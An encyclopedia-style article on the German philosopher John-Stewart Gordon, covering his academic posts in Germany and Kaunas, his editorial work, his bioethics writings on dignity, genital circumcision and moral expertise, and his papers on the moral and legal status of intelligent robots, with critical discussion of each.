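# John-Stewart Gordon: academic career and writings on bioethics, human rights and robot rights

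## Education, academic posts and editorial work

John-Stewart Gordon (born 1976) is a German-born philosopher who works in applied ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with practical questions in areas such as medicine, law or technology. He is Chief Researcher at Kaunas University of Technology (KTU) in Lithuania. From 2015 to 2022 he was full professor of philosophy at Vytautas Magnus University (VMU), also in Kaunas, and his name still appears with that title in a few places.

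Gordon began with Aristotle and with bioethics, the ethics of medicine and the life sciences, and wrote a good deal on human rights. Since the late 2010s he has focused increasingly on robots, asking whether a machine with advanced AI could matter morally for its own sake and whether it should then have rights. "Robot rights" in this debate means rights that robots themselves would hold, not rules that protect their owners or users.

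### Studies and first posts

Gordon was born in Westerland, on the North Sea island of Sylt, according to *Gordon, John-Stewart 1976-*, his entry in IxTheo, a library catalogue for theology and religious studies. He took an MA in philosophy and history at the University of Konstanz in 2001 and a PhD in philosophy at the University of Göttingen in 2005. Both dates come from an author note on the website of the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln.

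The note does not give the subject of Gordon's Göttingen doctoral thesis, but the thesis was probably published as *Aristoteles über Gerechtigkeit* ("Aristotle on Justice", 2007), a 383-page study of the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In that book, Aristotle separates justice in a wide sense, roughly lawful and decent conduct towards others, from a narrower justice that concerns fair shares and the righting of wrongs. Gordon's study came out two years after the doctorate, and the library catalogue files it under the keyword "Thesis". However, the catalogue entry names no university, and the keyword may only reflect the title of the publisher's series, *Thesen* ("theses" in the sense of propositions).

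He taught philosophy and bioethics at four German universities: Tübingen, the Ruhr University Bochum, Duisburg-Essen and Cologne. Akademibokhandeln's note gives no dates for any of them. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their publications, lists his report on a conference about justice in health care that a junior research group hosted in Bochum in March 2011, but the report doesn't show that he had a job there at the time.

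### From Queen's University to Kaunas

The dates are much more certain from 2009 onwards. The main source for the VMU years is the profile *John-Stewart Gordon* from the Academy of International Affairs NRW. The academy, in Bonn, North Rhine-Westphalia (NRW), hosted him as a fellow at the end of 2022. The source for his present job is a news item of 4 June in which KTU (2025) introduced him as a recent arrival.

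| Dates | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Visiting professor, Queen's University, Kingston, Canada | Akademibokhandeln |
| 2012–2015 | Permanent visiting professor, VMU | Akademibokhandeln |
| 2015–2022 | Full professor of philosophy, VMU | Academy of International Affairs NRW |
| 2018–2022 | Chief researcher, Faculty of Law, VMU | Academy of International Affairs NRW |
| From 2022 | Adjunct professor, Lithuanian University of Health Sciences, Kaunas | Academy of International Affairs NRW |
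| October–December 2022 | Fellow, Academy of International Affairs NRW, Bonn | Academy of International Affairs NRW |
| By June 2025 | Chief Researcher, KTU | KTU |
| 15 May–31 August 2025 | Research stay, Institute for Ethics in AI, University of Oxford | KTU |

The Bonn project concerned AI and human rights law, and the Oxford project examined the status of "artificial humanoids", Gordon's term for human-like machines with advanced AI. The academy also mentions earlier, undated research stays at Queen's, Toronto, Maynooth and the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, and several each at Oxford and Tallinn.

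All of Gordon's VMU posts ended in 2022. Besides the professorship and the law faculty post, he had headed a research cluster for applied ethics and led an EU-funded project on law and smart technologies, and the academy's profile gives 2022 as the end date for these last two roles. A junior colleague, Kęstutis Mosakas, was a research assistant in the cluster and a junior researcher in the project. Vytautas Magnus University's *Mosakas, Kęstutis* also gives 2022 as the end date for both of his jobs. None of these sources explains why Gordon left.

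Between the Bonn fellowship and the KTU appointment, the only post on record is the adjunct one at the Lithuanian University of Health Sciences, which PhilPeople marks as part-time. He was active there at least once in those years, since an abstract of his appears in the proceedings of a conference on animal-assisted therapy that its Veterinary Academy held in October 2024. KTU's June 2025 announcement gives no starting date, only the phrase "recently joined", which could mean that spring or some months before.

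### Where the records disagree

Gordon's professorship at Vytautas Magnus University (VMU) appears to have ended, since one profile gives the year it finished, but two other online sources still call him a professor there. The university's page *Department of Philosophy and Social Critique* lists him as "Professor", with interests including ancient practical philosophy, bioethics, disability and the philosophy of technology, but the page is undated and so is weaker evidence than the profile. IxTheo also calls him a VMU professor, but its entry is based on his homepage as it stood in January 2020, when the description was correct.

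The research database of Vytautas Magnus University lists 83 items under Gordon's name, and the list is still growing, with a book chapter from 2026 at the top. This shows a continuing connection of some kind with the university, but it does not establish that he holds a professorship there.

The author note to Gordon's latest book, *The Robot Rights Manifesto*, lists him as a "Permanent Visiting Professor" at VMU, the same title he had there before 2015. It describes his main job at KTU, in the Faculty of Social Sciences, Arts and Humanities, as "full professor equivalent". He is also an adjunct full professor in KTU's Department of Applied Informatics. Outside Lithuania, he is an associated member of the International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities at the University of Tübingen, where he once taught. He is also an associated fellow of the Bonn academy and a member of the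 Centre for Media Culture at Landshut University of Applied Sciences.

The author note omits the Lithuanian University of Health Sciences, while PhilPeople lists it as his only affiliation and omits KTU. Either he has given up the adjunct post or the note is incomplete. No record shows a new post in 2026.

### Editorial posts

Gordon's longest editorial connection is with *Bioethics*, whose editorial board he joined in 2007, two years after his doctorate. Board members usually advise a journal's editors and referee some manuscripts, while the editor in chief normally decides what gets published. Udo Schüklenk has been editor in chief of *Bioethics* since 1997, according to his staff page at Queen's University. He holds a chair at Queen's, in Kingston, where Gordon was visiting professor in 2009–2010. PhilPeople lists at least five pieces by Gordon in the journal between 2008 and 2023, including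 two on whether moral philosophers count as moral experts.

From 2007 to 2014 he was also an area editor and board member of the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a free online reference work. Area editors in such a project find authors for one field, arrange for experts to check the drafts and see the articles through to publication. It is not on record whether Gordon's field was bioethics, a category that includes articles on abortion, cloning, surrogate parenting and animals. In 2021 the encyclopedia published an article on the ethics of AI that PhilPeople lists under his name.

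The post closest to Gordon's present work is at *AI & Society*, a journal founded in 1987 that covers the social, cultural and philosophical side of information technology. He joined the editorial board in 2018 and became an associate editor in 2020. Associate editors typically handle individual submissions, choosing referees and recommending a decision. According to the publisher's page, full-length articles go through peer review, while the editorial board itself reviews contributions to "Curmudgeon Corner", a column of opinion pieces of about a thousand words.

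Gordon published several of his own pieces on AI in *AI & Society* while he held these roles. They include the paper *What do we owe to intelligent robots?* (2020) and, in a single 2021 issue, a book review and a two-page piece on AI and law that was probably an introduction to a themed group of articles. Academics often publish in journals they help to run, and another editor usually handles the paper as a safeguard. The overlap is still relevant to readers of his work on robots, because a fair share of it appeared in this journal.

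He sat on the board of the *Baltic Journal of Law & Politics* from 2018 to 2022, the same years he held a post in VMU's law faculty. He had published in the journal in 2015, on human rights and cultural identity. He is also general editor of Brill's book series *Philosophy and Human Rights*.

All these dates come from the Bonn academy's profile, which describes the posts at *Bioethics*, *AI & Society* and Brill as current. The profile dates from about the time of his fellowship there in late 2022, and the newer author note to *The Robot Rights Manifesto* mentions no editorial work. Whether he still holds the three posts in 2026 is unconfirmed.

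### Basic concepts

Applied ethics starts from a practical problem, such as whether a doctor may keep a grim diagnosis from a patient, or who should be held responsible for an accident that happens while a car is driving itself. General moral theory is concerned with what makes any action right or wrong.

A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Someone who smashes a neighbour's bicycle wrongs the neighbour, but nobody thinks they wrong the bicycle. Most people would say that someone who kicks the neighbour's dog wrongs the dog as well as the neighbour.

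Philosophers often explain moral status by saying that a being has it when its interests count for its own sake. Gordon objects to applying this account to animals. In the 2024 conference abstract in Vytautas Magnus University's database, he argues that having interests requires self-awareness and higher-order reasoning, which animals typically lack. He prefers to speak directly of the capacity to feel pain or suffer, or of sapience (roughly, the ability to reason and understand). But many who speak of animal interests mean only that some things are good for animals, as food is good for a dog even though the dog can't reflect on its interest in being fed. On this reading, the dispute is largely about vocabulary, since both sides agree that the dog's pain counts.

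*Personhood*, the standing of a person, can be moral or legal. Moral personhood rests on ethical criteria, while the law grants legal personhood. A limited company can own a building, sign contracts and go to court, so it is a legal person, but it has no feelings or thoughts and nobody considers it a moral one. Gordon drew a similar line for robots in *War for Protection of Our Data Is Already Lost*, a Vytautas Magnus University interview from about 2017. He said a robot might count as a person if it met criteria such as rationality, autonomy, consciousness and self-consciousness, but whether people would then be willing to give it moral rights and legal status was "a separate question".

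On the *properties-based approach*, a being's moral status depends on what the being is like, for example whether it is sentient (able to feel), rational or autonomous. A hiker who finds an injured hermit has to help him because he is in pain and wants to live, even if he has no friends or family and everyone has forgotten him. Gordon supports this approach in the 2026 chapter, whose abstract is also in the VMU database. There he stresses cognitive properties, such as rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness, and he wants criteria that don't depend on species.

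Gordon himself raised the difficult case for this approach in the interview. People with severe mental impairments may lack rationality and autonomy, yet we give them moral and legal rights because they belong to the human species. If the criteria must be independent of species, these people's rights need another basis. The capacity to suffer would be an obvious candidate, and it would also extend rights to many animals.

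The *social-relational approach* looks instead at a being's relations with others. A pig and a dog may be about equally clever and equally able to feel pain, but the dog has a name and a home, and its family would be horrified at the thought of eating it. On the relational view, that bond is part of what gives the dog its moral standing. Gill (2020), in an editorial for *AI & Society*, describes the same idea as applied to machines that seem to act morally. Its supporters hold that if our encounters with such machines strike us as robustly ethical, we seem to owe the machines certain treatment. One practical advantage is that nobody has to prove first that a machine is conscious. The obvious worry is about beings that nobody has bonded with, such as a stray dog, which feels a kick just as much as a pet does.

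## From bioethics to robot ethics: the research groups in Kaunas

Gordon came to Kaunas as a specialist in bioethics and human rights, and he kept publishing on both. From 2016 he also led two research groups at VMU, which included colleagues from law and informatics. Much of his work on robots came out of these groups.

### Dignity, custom and moral expertise

People on opposite sides of a dispute often appeal to human dignity. In the debate over assisted dying, for example, one side argues that dignity requires letting patients choose when to die, while the other argues that killing a patient violates dignity even when the patient asks for it. If dignity supports both conclusions, it is hard to see what the concept adds to the debate.

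Gordon starts from this objection in "Indignity and Old Age", a 2018 article in *Bioethics* whose abstract appears on PhilPeople. He tries to avoid it by beginning with indignity. He treats dignity as a "formal principle", which presumably means that it has little content of its own and gets it from cases where someone suffers an indignity. He identifies these cases by vulnerability, which he thinks we can verify. For example, we can check that an old woman is vulnerable because she can't get out of bed unaided, and we don't need a theory of dignity to see that staff who leave her lying in wet sheets have wronged her.

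This account works well where hardly anyone disagrees, but it helps less in hard cases. Some patients find it undignified to depend on others for everything, while others find it undignified to be told that such a life isn't worth living. Both views can be about the same vulnerable person, so even when we know who is at risk, we still have to judge which treatment wrongs them. The account does, however, cover people whom many theories of dignity leave out. Someone with advanced dementia may have lost most of her rationality and autonomy, but she is at least as vulnerable as anyone else.

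Gordon's most controversial article in bioethics is probably *Reconciling female genital circumcision with universal human rights*, published online in 2017 in *Developing World Bioethics*. "Female genital circumcision" is his term for a range of practices that others usually call female genital mutilation. The common view is that every version violates the rights to health, physical integrity and individual autonomy. Gordon proposes a "mediating approach", under which one version, the removal of the clitoral foreskin, can be compatible with human rights.

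He does not think the practice is good. According to BioEdge's *Is a defence of female genital cutting possible?*, he believes that nobody should practise it at all. His argument is that people live embedded in communities, and the way a community sees a woman shapes the way she sees herself. Where circumcision brings respect, a woman without it may pay a heavy price. He therefore accepts the mildest form under several conditions:

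- The girl or woman must give informed consent herself, since her parents' consent is not enough.
- A medically trained person must carry out the procedure with disinfected instruments, and anaesthesia should be available.
- There must be no social or political pressure, and a woman who refuses must not suffer any disadvantage.

For forms that carry severe health risks, he wants active discouragement, up to and including prohibition.

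The condition about pressure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Gordon tolerates the practice because women who don't undergo it lose standing, and he notes that girls often want it because they fear being left behind. But a girl who will lose her friends' respect if she says no is under social pressure. In a community where girls could refuse without losing standing, the condition would be easy to meet, but the main reason for making an exception would be gone.

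Other writers reject negotiating over particular forms of genital cutting. Earp and Steinfeld (2017) argue for a right to bodily integrity and "genital autonomy" that is the same for everyone. They point out that Western debates treat the cutting of girls, the circumcision of boys and "normalizing" surgery on intersex children (children with atypical sex characteristics) as three separate subjects. How far Gordon disagrees with this view depends on what he counts as consent. A defender of genital autonomy could perhaps agree with him if he means the informed consent of someone old enough to decide, but the two positions conflict if he thinks a young girl's wish is enough.

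Gordon also took part in a debate about whether moral philosophers are moral experts. Hospitals and governments often put philosophers on ethics committees, which seems to assume that they know something about right and wrong that other people don't. David Archard, a British philosopher, denied this in "Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts". He dismissed some familiar reasons for doubt, such as the extreme disagreement among moral philosophers. He argued instead that moral theories start from common-sense morality, the judgments that ordinary people already make, so philosophers who depend on those judgments seem badly placed to claim better moral knowledge than ordinary people have.

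In his reply, *Moral philosophers are moral experts!* (2013), Gordon aimed to refute this argument. One possible answer to Archard is that a discipline can start from common judgments and still go beyond them, as astronomy began with what anyone can see in the night sky. But astronomers can test their theories by prediction, and it's not clear what the equivalent would be in ethics.

Few people would deny that moral philosophers are experts in the sense that they are good at working out what a theory implies and at spotting bad arguments. The claim that their moral judgments are more likely to be true is much stronger, and *Philosophers in research ethics committees*, an interview study, names Gordon and Peter Singer as two of the very few authors who have argued for it. The committee members interviewed did not see themselves as ethics experts.

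Gordon returned to the subject in 2023 with "Moral expertise revisited", also in *Bioethics*. The paper focuses on moral advice and moral testimony, and applies its results to medicine, especially the clinic. Relying on moral testimony means believing that something is right or wrong because someone else says so. Suppose a hospital's ethics consultant tells a family that it would be permissible to switch off a ventilator. If consultants' judgments are more reliable, the family has some reason to take the consultant's word, much as they would take a doctor's word about a drug. Many people would still feel that the family ought to understand the reasons before acting.

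Gordon's books from these years range more widely. With Holger Burckhart he edited *Global Ethics and Moral Responsibility* (2014), on Hans Jonas, a philosopher who warned that technological progress could harm humanity and nature. *Human Rights and Disability* (2016), another edited volume, concerns the shift from treating people with impairments as medical cases who depend on charity to recognising their rights to support, inclusion and participation. In *Ethik als Methode* ("Ethics as Method", 2019) he argues that no single moral principle can solve every moral problem and that each traditional theory gets one part of morality right. He has also kept working in bioethics. His textbook *Bioethics: An Opinionated Introduction*, which the bookseller Schweitzer dates to April 2026, includes patient autonomy, disability and ageing among its topics.

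### The Research Cluster for Applied Ethics

Gordon founded the cluster at Vytautas Magnus University in 2016 and headed it until 2022. The university's *Research on Applied Ethics* lists two main goals for the cluster. Members were to do research in applied ethics that would be useful to the social sciences and in practice, and to publish in peer-reviewed international journals and apply together for research grants.

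The cluster had eight priority areas:

- bioethics and disability
- caring and nursing
- conflict management
- the ethics of ageing
- human rights and new technologies, including data protection and privacy
- legal ethics
- moral expertise
- robot ethics

Three of these (disability, ageing and moral expertise) match the subjects of Gordon's own bioethical work. Only two of the eight are about technology, so the cluster was not mainly an AI group at first.

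The cluster's membership helps to explain why it moved towards law and technology. Of its eight main researchers besides Gordon, four came from the Faculty of Law, two from social sciences, one from informatics and one from political science. The university's description of the cluster also mentions medicine, business, theology and education, but none of the main researchers belonged to a faculty of medicine or theology. Because the cluster had four lawyers and an informatics professor, Vladislav Fomin, a joint grant application on the regulation of technology was a natural choice.

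### The project on law and smart technologies

The grant funded the "Integration Study on Future Law, Ethics and Smart Technologies" (some sources have "Intelligent" instead of "Smart"), with Gordon as principal investigator. Vytautas Magnus University's *Integration Study of Future Law, Ethics and Intelligent Technologies (FUTURE)* describes the main problem as how to regulate smart technologies and robotics so that they increase society's welfare without violating its fundamental values. The team planned to draft regulatory guidelines, develop model courses on the ethics and law of these technologies, prepare guidelines for the further training of lawyers, and build an international network of researchers.

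The sources differ on when the project began. The Bonn academy's profile of Gordon gives 2017–2022, and the Faculty of Law at Vytautas Magnus University also lists the project under 2017 in *Implemented projects*. The university's profile of Kęstutis Mosakas, a junior researcher on the project, gives 2018–2022. Most likely the project formally began in 2017 and the main work started the following year. Gordon's post in the law faculty dates from 2018, which would fit.

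According to Vytautas Magnus University's *Conference to Discuss the Future Law, Ethics, and Smart Technologies*, the European Social Fund financed the project under a grant agreement with the Research Council of Lithuania. The academy calls the project EU-funded, and a university interview with Gordon names the Research Council as the funder; both accounts are consistent with this arrangement. The faculty's project page gives no budget, and the size of the grant does not seem to be public.

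The project page lists no partner institution either. Outside researchers took part mainly through conferences and books. In February 2020 the university and the Lithuanian parliament held a conference in the parliament's Constitution Hall in Vilnius. The keynote speakers were David Gunkel, an American philosopher who has written two books on the moral standing of machines, and Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI then at Eindhoven. Gordon chaired a second conference in Kaunas in September 2021. The programme, Vytautas Magnus University's *The Future of Legal Education* (2021), includes a talk called "Who will teach Fortnite law?" and keynotes on explainable AI in law and on using computers to construct proof in criminal cases.

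Two volumes in Brill's series *Philosophy and Human Rights*, which Gordon edits, belong to this line of work. *Smart Technologies and Fundamental Rights* (Gordon, 2020) collects fourteen articles on AI and fundamental rights. Its chapters show disagreement within Gordon's own circle. Gunkel wrote "Robot Rights – Thinking the Unthinkable", and the next chapter, by Mosakas, defends the "standard properties-based view" of moral standing, which Gunkel rejects. Other chapters deal with health technologies, rules for regulators and public shaming on social media. Brill also interviewed Gordon, and *AI & Society* published the four-page text as *Smart technologies and fundamental rights* (2021).

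The second volume, *Future law, ethics, and smart technologies* (2023), is a textbook of twenty chapters, written mainly for law students. Its topics include biased algorithms, self-driving cars, electronic personhood and the limits of automating law. Its appendices contain guidelines for regulating information technologies, regulating robotics and improving lawyers' qualifications, so the team delivered at least the guidelines it had promised. Gordon and Mosakas wrote the robotics guidelines. Mosakas, who was still a doctoral student for most of the project, wrote or co-wrote six of the chapters, twice as many as Gordon.

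### The interview: lost data and hard cases

Gordon explained the project in the VMU interview. The headline came from his view on privacy that "we have already lost the war for the protection of our data". He gave the example of the Lithuanian personal identification number, which people use for everything from phone contracts to insurance. He said that anyone who obtained it could find out everything a person has done with it. He also mentioned Apple's refusal to unlock a terrorist's phone for the FBI, which later got into it anyway. He concluded that it is naive to expect complete security and that the state can access people's data whenever it wants.

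The Apple case supports the first of these conclusions better than the second. It shows that a determined agency can break into one phone that it physically holds, not that it can read everyone's data at will. Even if no system is completely secure, the law can limit what data companies and governments may collect and punish them for misusing it. Gordon can't have thought the subject pointless, since data protection was one of his cluster's priorities.

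The more important part of the interview for his later work is a series of comparisons. When Vytautas Magnus University asked about robot rights, he began with the debate about when a human embryo or foetus becomes a person. An embryo develops gradually, which makes it hard to justify any line between "not yet a person" and "now a person". Engineers might improve a robot just as gradually, with no single upgrade that obviously makes it a person. But an embryo normally grows into a being that can think, and many people think this potential already matters morally. It is much less clear what potential an unfinished robot would have.

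He then turned to animals, citing the utilitarian principle that we should not purposely harm any being that can feel pain. People also tend to rank animals and give more protection to those they consider more developed. Applied to robots, the principle about pain would protect a simple robot that could suffer but not a brilliant one that felt nothing. Ranking by development might well do the opposite.

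His third comparison, with people who have severe mental impairments, causes the most trouble for any test based on rationality. The problem comes from three claims that are each plausible:

1. A being has moral rights only if it is rational and autonomous.
2. Some people with severe cognitive impairments are neither.
3. Those people have moral rights.

The three can't all be true. The second is a matter of fact and hardly anyone would give up the third, so the first has to change.

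One way to change it is to add that all human beings have moral rights, whatever their abilities. Most people probably think this, as Gordon noted, but it doesn't yet explain why species should matter. It also has the awkward consequence that a robot would have to pass a test of rationality that no human being has to take. Appealing to the potential for rationality may help with embryos, but it doesn't help with people whose impairments are lifelong.

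The other answer is that rationality is sufficient for moral rights but not necessary, so the capacity to suffer could also be a basis for them. Gordon's article on old age suggests vulnerability as a similar ground, although he does not use it there to settle who has rights. This answer seems better, but it changes the question about robots, because we would still have to ask whether a machine could suffer even if it turned out not to be rational.

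### Kęstutis Mosakas

Kęstutis Mosakas took up this question in his doctorate, which Gordon supervised. According to Vytautas Magnus University, Mosakas first took a degree in English philology and then a master's in practical philosophy. He defended his thesis, "Moral and Legal Rights for Intelligent Robots", on 10 February 2023. Mosakas (2024) turned the thesis into a book, *Rights for Intelligent Robots?*, in which he acknowledges the project's European funding and writes that the book might never have appeared without Gordon's support.

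Mosakas argues that only a conscious being, one that has experiences of its own, can have moral status. If a being is conscious, either sentience or sapience is enough. He rejects the idea that robots would matter less because they are not organic, have a different origin or can be copied. Since nobody can observe another mind directly, he suggests that we hold degrees of belief about a machine's mind, based on both its internal structure and its behaviour.

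Mosakas agrees with Gordon on much of this. Both hold that moral status depends on a being's characteristics, not its species. In his 2024 abstract on animals, Gordon appeals to the capacity to suffer or to sapience, nearly the same pair that Mosakas uses. Mosakas also declines to argue from any single moral theory, much as Gordon had recommended in *Ethik als Methode*.

Gordon and Mosakas differ more on consciousness. In the interview, Gordon named it as only one of several criteria of personhood. The abstract of his later paper "Artificial moral and legal personhood" lists rationality, autonomy and social relations, but not consciousness. This may not be a real disagreement, since both lists are only examples and personhood is a higher standing than bare moral status. Still, Mosakas is stricter, because on his account a machine that reasoned and talked like a person but had no experiences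 would not have moral status.

Mosakas goes further than Gordon did in the interview by arguing that such a machine could still matter morally. He combines the properties-based approach with a relational one, so that some things without minds have moral worth because of what they mean to people. A grave might be one example. He rejects relations as the sole basis for moral consideration, partly because that would leave socially isolated beings unprotected, but he thinks they could give some robots moral worth long before any robot is conscious. In law, he supports personhood for sapient machines and considers weaker protection for robots that merely look or act like humans or animals.

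His account also gives a clear answer to Gordon's hard case. A person with a severe cognitive impairment who can feel pain has moral status because she is sentient, regardless of her rationality or species. People who have permanently lost consciousness are more difficult because they fail Mosakas's main test. On his view, their moral status would probably have to depend on what they mean to others.

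## Papers on the moral status of robots, alone and with Gunkel and Nyholm

Most of Gordon's papers on robots date from his years leading the project on law and smart technologies. He wrote some of them alone, one with David Gunkel, and two with Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology. Some of this work is about how to make robots behave morally towards people, but most of it is about whether people would owe robots anything.

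### Teaching ethics to machines

Gordon's *Building Moral Robots* (2019), published in the February 2020 issue of *Science and Engineering Ethics*, is about the errors that programmers without training in ethics make when they try to build moral machines. Some of these are "rookie mistakes" that better knowledge would correct. *What is a moral machine?* (2020), a blog post from the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics in Uppsala, calls the article clarifying and describes two of the errors. One is treating a few famous principles of bioethics as the whole of ethics. The other is thinking that a computer can become moral by analysing enough individual cases.

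Serious researchers came close to these errors with a program called MoralDM. It weighs consequences unless a "sacred value" is at stake, in which case it applies fixed duties. Its designers checked its answers against psychological studies of what most people decide. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Gordon and Nyholm praise the combination of theories but reject the check, because what most people believe is right may not be right. In a society where most people approved of slavery, a program would have to classify slavery as acceptable to pass this test.

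Gordon's second type of problem is harder because it arises where trained ethicists disagree. He recommends that a moral robot avoid what is clearly immoral and otherwise use a pluralistic method, so that its designers don't build in the bias of a single theory. This is sensible advice for a human committee, but I doubt a programmer could do much with it, because somebody has to judge which of two conflicting considerations matters more, and nobody knows how to write down a method for making that judgment.

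### What people would owe a moral robot

In "What do we owe to intelligent robots?", published online in April 2018 and in the journal's 2020 volume, Gordon assumes that engineers will eventually succeed in building intelligent robots. He argues that a robot able to reason and decide about moral matters as well as a human would be a full *moral agent*, a being that can act rightly or wrongly, and not just a *moral patient*, a being that others can wrong but that can't itself do wrong. He concludes that it should have full moral rights, including a right to life.

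Gordon gives four arguments, which he thinks are convincing only in combination. The first is about exploitation. A manufacturer might say that it can do as it likes with a robot because it built it, but parents also "produce" their children and don't own them. The second is the Kantian argument that if dignity comes from the ability to act on moral principles, a machine with that ability has dignity too. But he adds that if engineers could restore a robot's whole personality from a backup, it might be acceptable to send the robot into danger in place of a human, who can't be replaced.

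Gordon's third argument is that we should apply the same tests for moral status to robots as to other beings. Kant's test was moral autonomy and Jeremy Bentham's was the capacity to feel pain, and a robot that passed either should have moral status, whatever it is made of. His last argument is that people who mistreat humanlike machines may grow callous towards humans. He admits that this gives the robot itself no claim on anyone. It supports rules about how people behave, much like a rule against smashing up a public garden.

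Gordon answers the familiar objection that a machine only follows its program by citing AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go from the rules alone and then beat its predecessor by 100 games to nil. He expects that such a system could quickly outperform existing moral programs, including MoralDM. This is hard to reconcile with *Building Moral Robots*. AlphaGo Zero could teach itself because every game of Go ends with a winner, so the program always found out whether its play had worked. Moral decisions have no final score, so someone would have to mark the machine's answers, and the machine would learn that person's moral views.

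Gordon has a stronger reply to the objection that robots can't be moral agents because they lack free will. He points out that these critics must prove both that humans have free will and that moral agency requires it, and philosophers dispute both claims.

The most serious problem with Gordon's case is that it rests mainly on what a robot can do, and a robot might do all of it without feeling anything. His argument about exploitation refers to the robot's own interests and wishes. If nothing is ever pleasant or unpleasant for the robot, it's unclear how forced labour could be bad for it. Gordon could say that rational beings deserve respect even if nothing can hurt them, but then his case would depend almost entirely on the Kantian argument.

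### Electronic persons

"Artificial moral and legal personhood", in the 2021 volume of *AI & Society*, moves from ethics to law. Gordon revised it during research stays in 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and at Tallinn Law School.

He starts from a 2017 European Parliament resolution with recommendations on civil law rules for robotics. In paragraph 59(f), Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" required to make good any damage they caused. According to the RENFORCE Blog (2018), this status might apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. The blog also describes a March 2018 open letter in which Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, urged the Commission not to create such a status and complained that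 the idea relied on science fiction.

In his abstract on PhilPeople, Gordon asks whether robots should become moral and legal persons once they reach a certain standard of rationality, autonomy and social relations. Roughly, such a robot could act for reasons, direct its own conduct and take part in life with others. Gordon agrees with the critics that existing robots fall well short of this, but he sides with the Parliament about future robots. He thinks that a robot comparable to a human being should have both kinds of personhood, and that refusing legal personhood to a highly intelligent robot would violate its moral rights.

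He tests this by comparing robots with companies and animals. Companies are already legal persons, but humans direct them, and the law treats a company as a person partly so that people it harms can get compensation. Animals act without human direction, but they can't perform legal duties, which is a common reason for denying them legal personhood. A humanlike robot would differ from both because it could both act for itself and understand its obligations.

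However, the Parliament was asking a different question from Gordon's. It wanted to know who pays when an autonomous machine injures someone. A robot wouldn't need to be rational for that, any more than a company does, but it would need insurance or a fund in its name. So the differences between today's robots and humans don't settle whether electronic personhood would be useful. The better objection is that a manufacturer could put only a small sum into the robot's fund, leaving victims with nothing once it ran out.

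The Parliament moved away from the idea in October 2020, when it declined in three resolutions to give AI legal personality. In *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) disagreed with this decision.

### The paper with David Gunkel

Gordon and Gunkel co-wrote *Moral Status and Intelligent Robots*, although they disagree about where moral status comes from. The thirty-page article appeared online in 2021 and then in the March 2022 issue of the *Southern Journal of Philosophy*.

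Gunkel holds that we first meet another being in a relationship and that its moral status emerges from how we respond to it, not from a prior judgment about what is inside it. He thinks the question of whether machines belong to the moral community has no final answer, and that people have to ask it again in each situation.

Gordon and Gunkel's disagreement is clearest in their separate writings. In his 2018 paper, Gordon called Gunkel's first book on the subject excellent but complained that it left the main question undecided. He also noticed that Gunkel wanted to abolish the division between moral agents and moral patients but kept using both terms. Gordon suggested "moral being" as a replacement. Gunkel objects to the properties-based approach because philosophers have never agreed on which property matters. Some say sentience, others consciousness or autonomy.

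Suppose a widow talks every evening to a household robot that remembers her stories, asks after her sister and teases her about her cooking. She calls it her friend. Suppose also that the robot has no experiences at all.

If moral status requires sentience, this robot has no moral status. If it requires rationality and autonomy, as Gordon tends to say, a simple chat program would not have it, but a robot that could reason and run its own life might, even though it felt nothing. Two supporters of the properties-based approach could therefore disagree about whether the same robot has moral status. They would still agree that the widow's nephew shouldn't smash it, because that would hurt her.

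On the social-relational approach, the friendship can give the robot moral standing, so the nephew may wrong the robot as well as his aunt. This fits how she would probably feel. But it's not clear what happens to the robot's standing when she dies, or when she gets bored with it and buys a newer model. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the general point that if status depends on people's willingness to enter into relations, people can deny it to a robot by refusing.

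Gunkel's best reply would be to challenge the second supposition, because nobody could know that the robot experiences nothing, and the widow never had direct access to her husband's mind either. I think this shows that the properties-based approach is hard to apply, but not that it is false. A doctor who can't tell whether an unresponsive patient feels pain may give an anaesthetic anyway because pain matters.

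Gordon has at times given relations a role in his own account. In the 2018 paper he wrote that a robot's moral status is "not a matter of popular vote or social opinion", but he also discussed Paro, a furry robot seal that residents of care homes grow attached to, and allowed that strong attachment to a robot might eventually justify giving it moral rights. By the time of the encyclopedia entry, he saw relations as only a practical benefit, because they make it easier for people to welcome robots that already have moral status on other grounds.

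His most recent statement is firmer. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) raises five objections to the social-relational approach:

- It makes a being's status depend on human recognition.
- It neglects the being's own properties.
- It is biased towards humans.
- It leaves out AI that isn't social, which would presumably include a system that reasons brilliantly but never talks to anyone.
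- It invites exploitation.

The first and last objections are connected because an owner who profits from a robot's work has a good reason not to befriend it. *Thinking unwise* raises a similar objection about human bias and adds that the relational view leads to relativism. If one family treats a robot as a friend and another treats the same model as an appliance, the view gives little guidance about what anyone ought to do.

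Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, find shortcomings in the standards of both approaches and propose "relational continuity" instead. *Dangerous liaisons* asks how social AI affects the moral status of humans. It concludes that the technology causes trouble both for theories that base human status on special human traits and for theories that base it on relations between people. The first kind of theory has trouble because, if rationality is what makes humans special, a rational machine makes them less special.

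### The work with Sven Nyholm

Gordon and Nyholm's encyclopedia entry surveys AI ethics, from biased algorithms to self-driving cars. *Social Robots and Society*, a later book chapter, cites the entry under both names. The entry's timetable already looks odd because it places AI governance in the period from the 2040s, although the European Parliament had been passing resolutions on the subject since 2017.

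The entry compares the relational approach to moral status with two others. The "autonomy approach" follows Kant, for whom a person is a rational and autonomous being. Gordon and Nyholm stress that Kant thought humans deserved respect because of their autonomy, not their species, so a machine could qualify. The "indirect duties approach" comes from Kant's remarks on animals. The researcher Kate Darling applies it to social robots, arguing that abusing them may traumatise or desensitise onlookers and make the abuser crueller to people. She would protect lifelike robots when society cares deeply enough about them.

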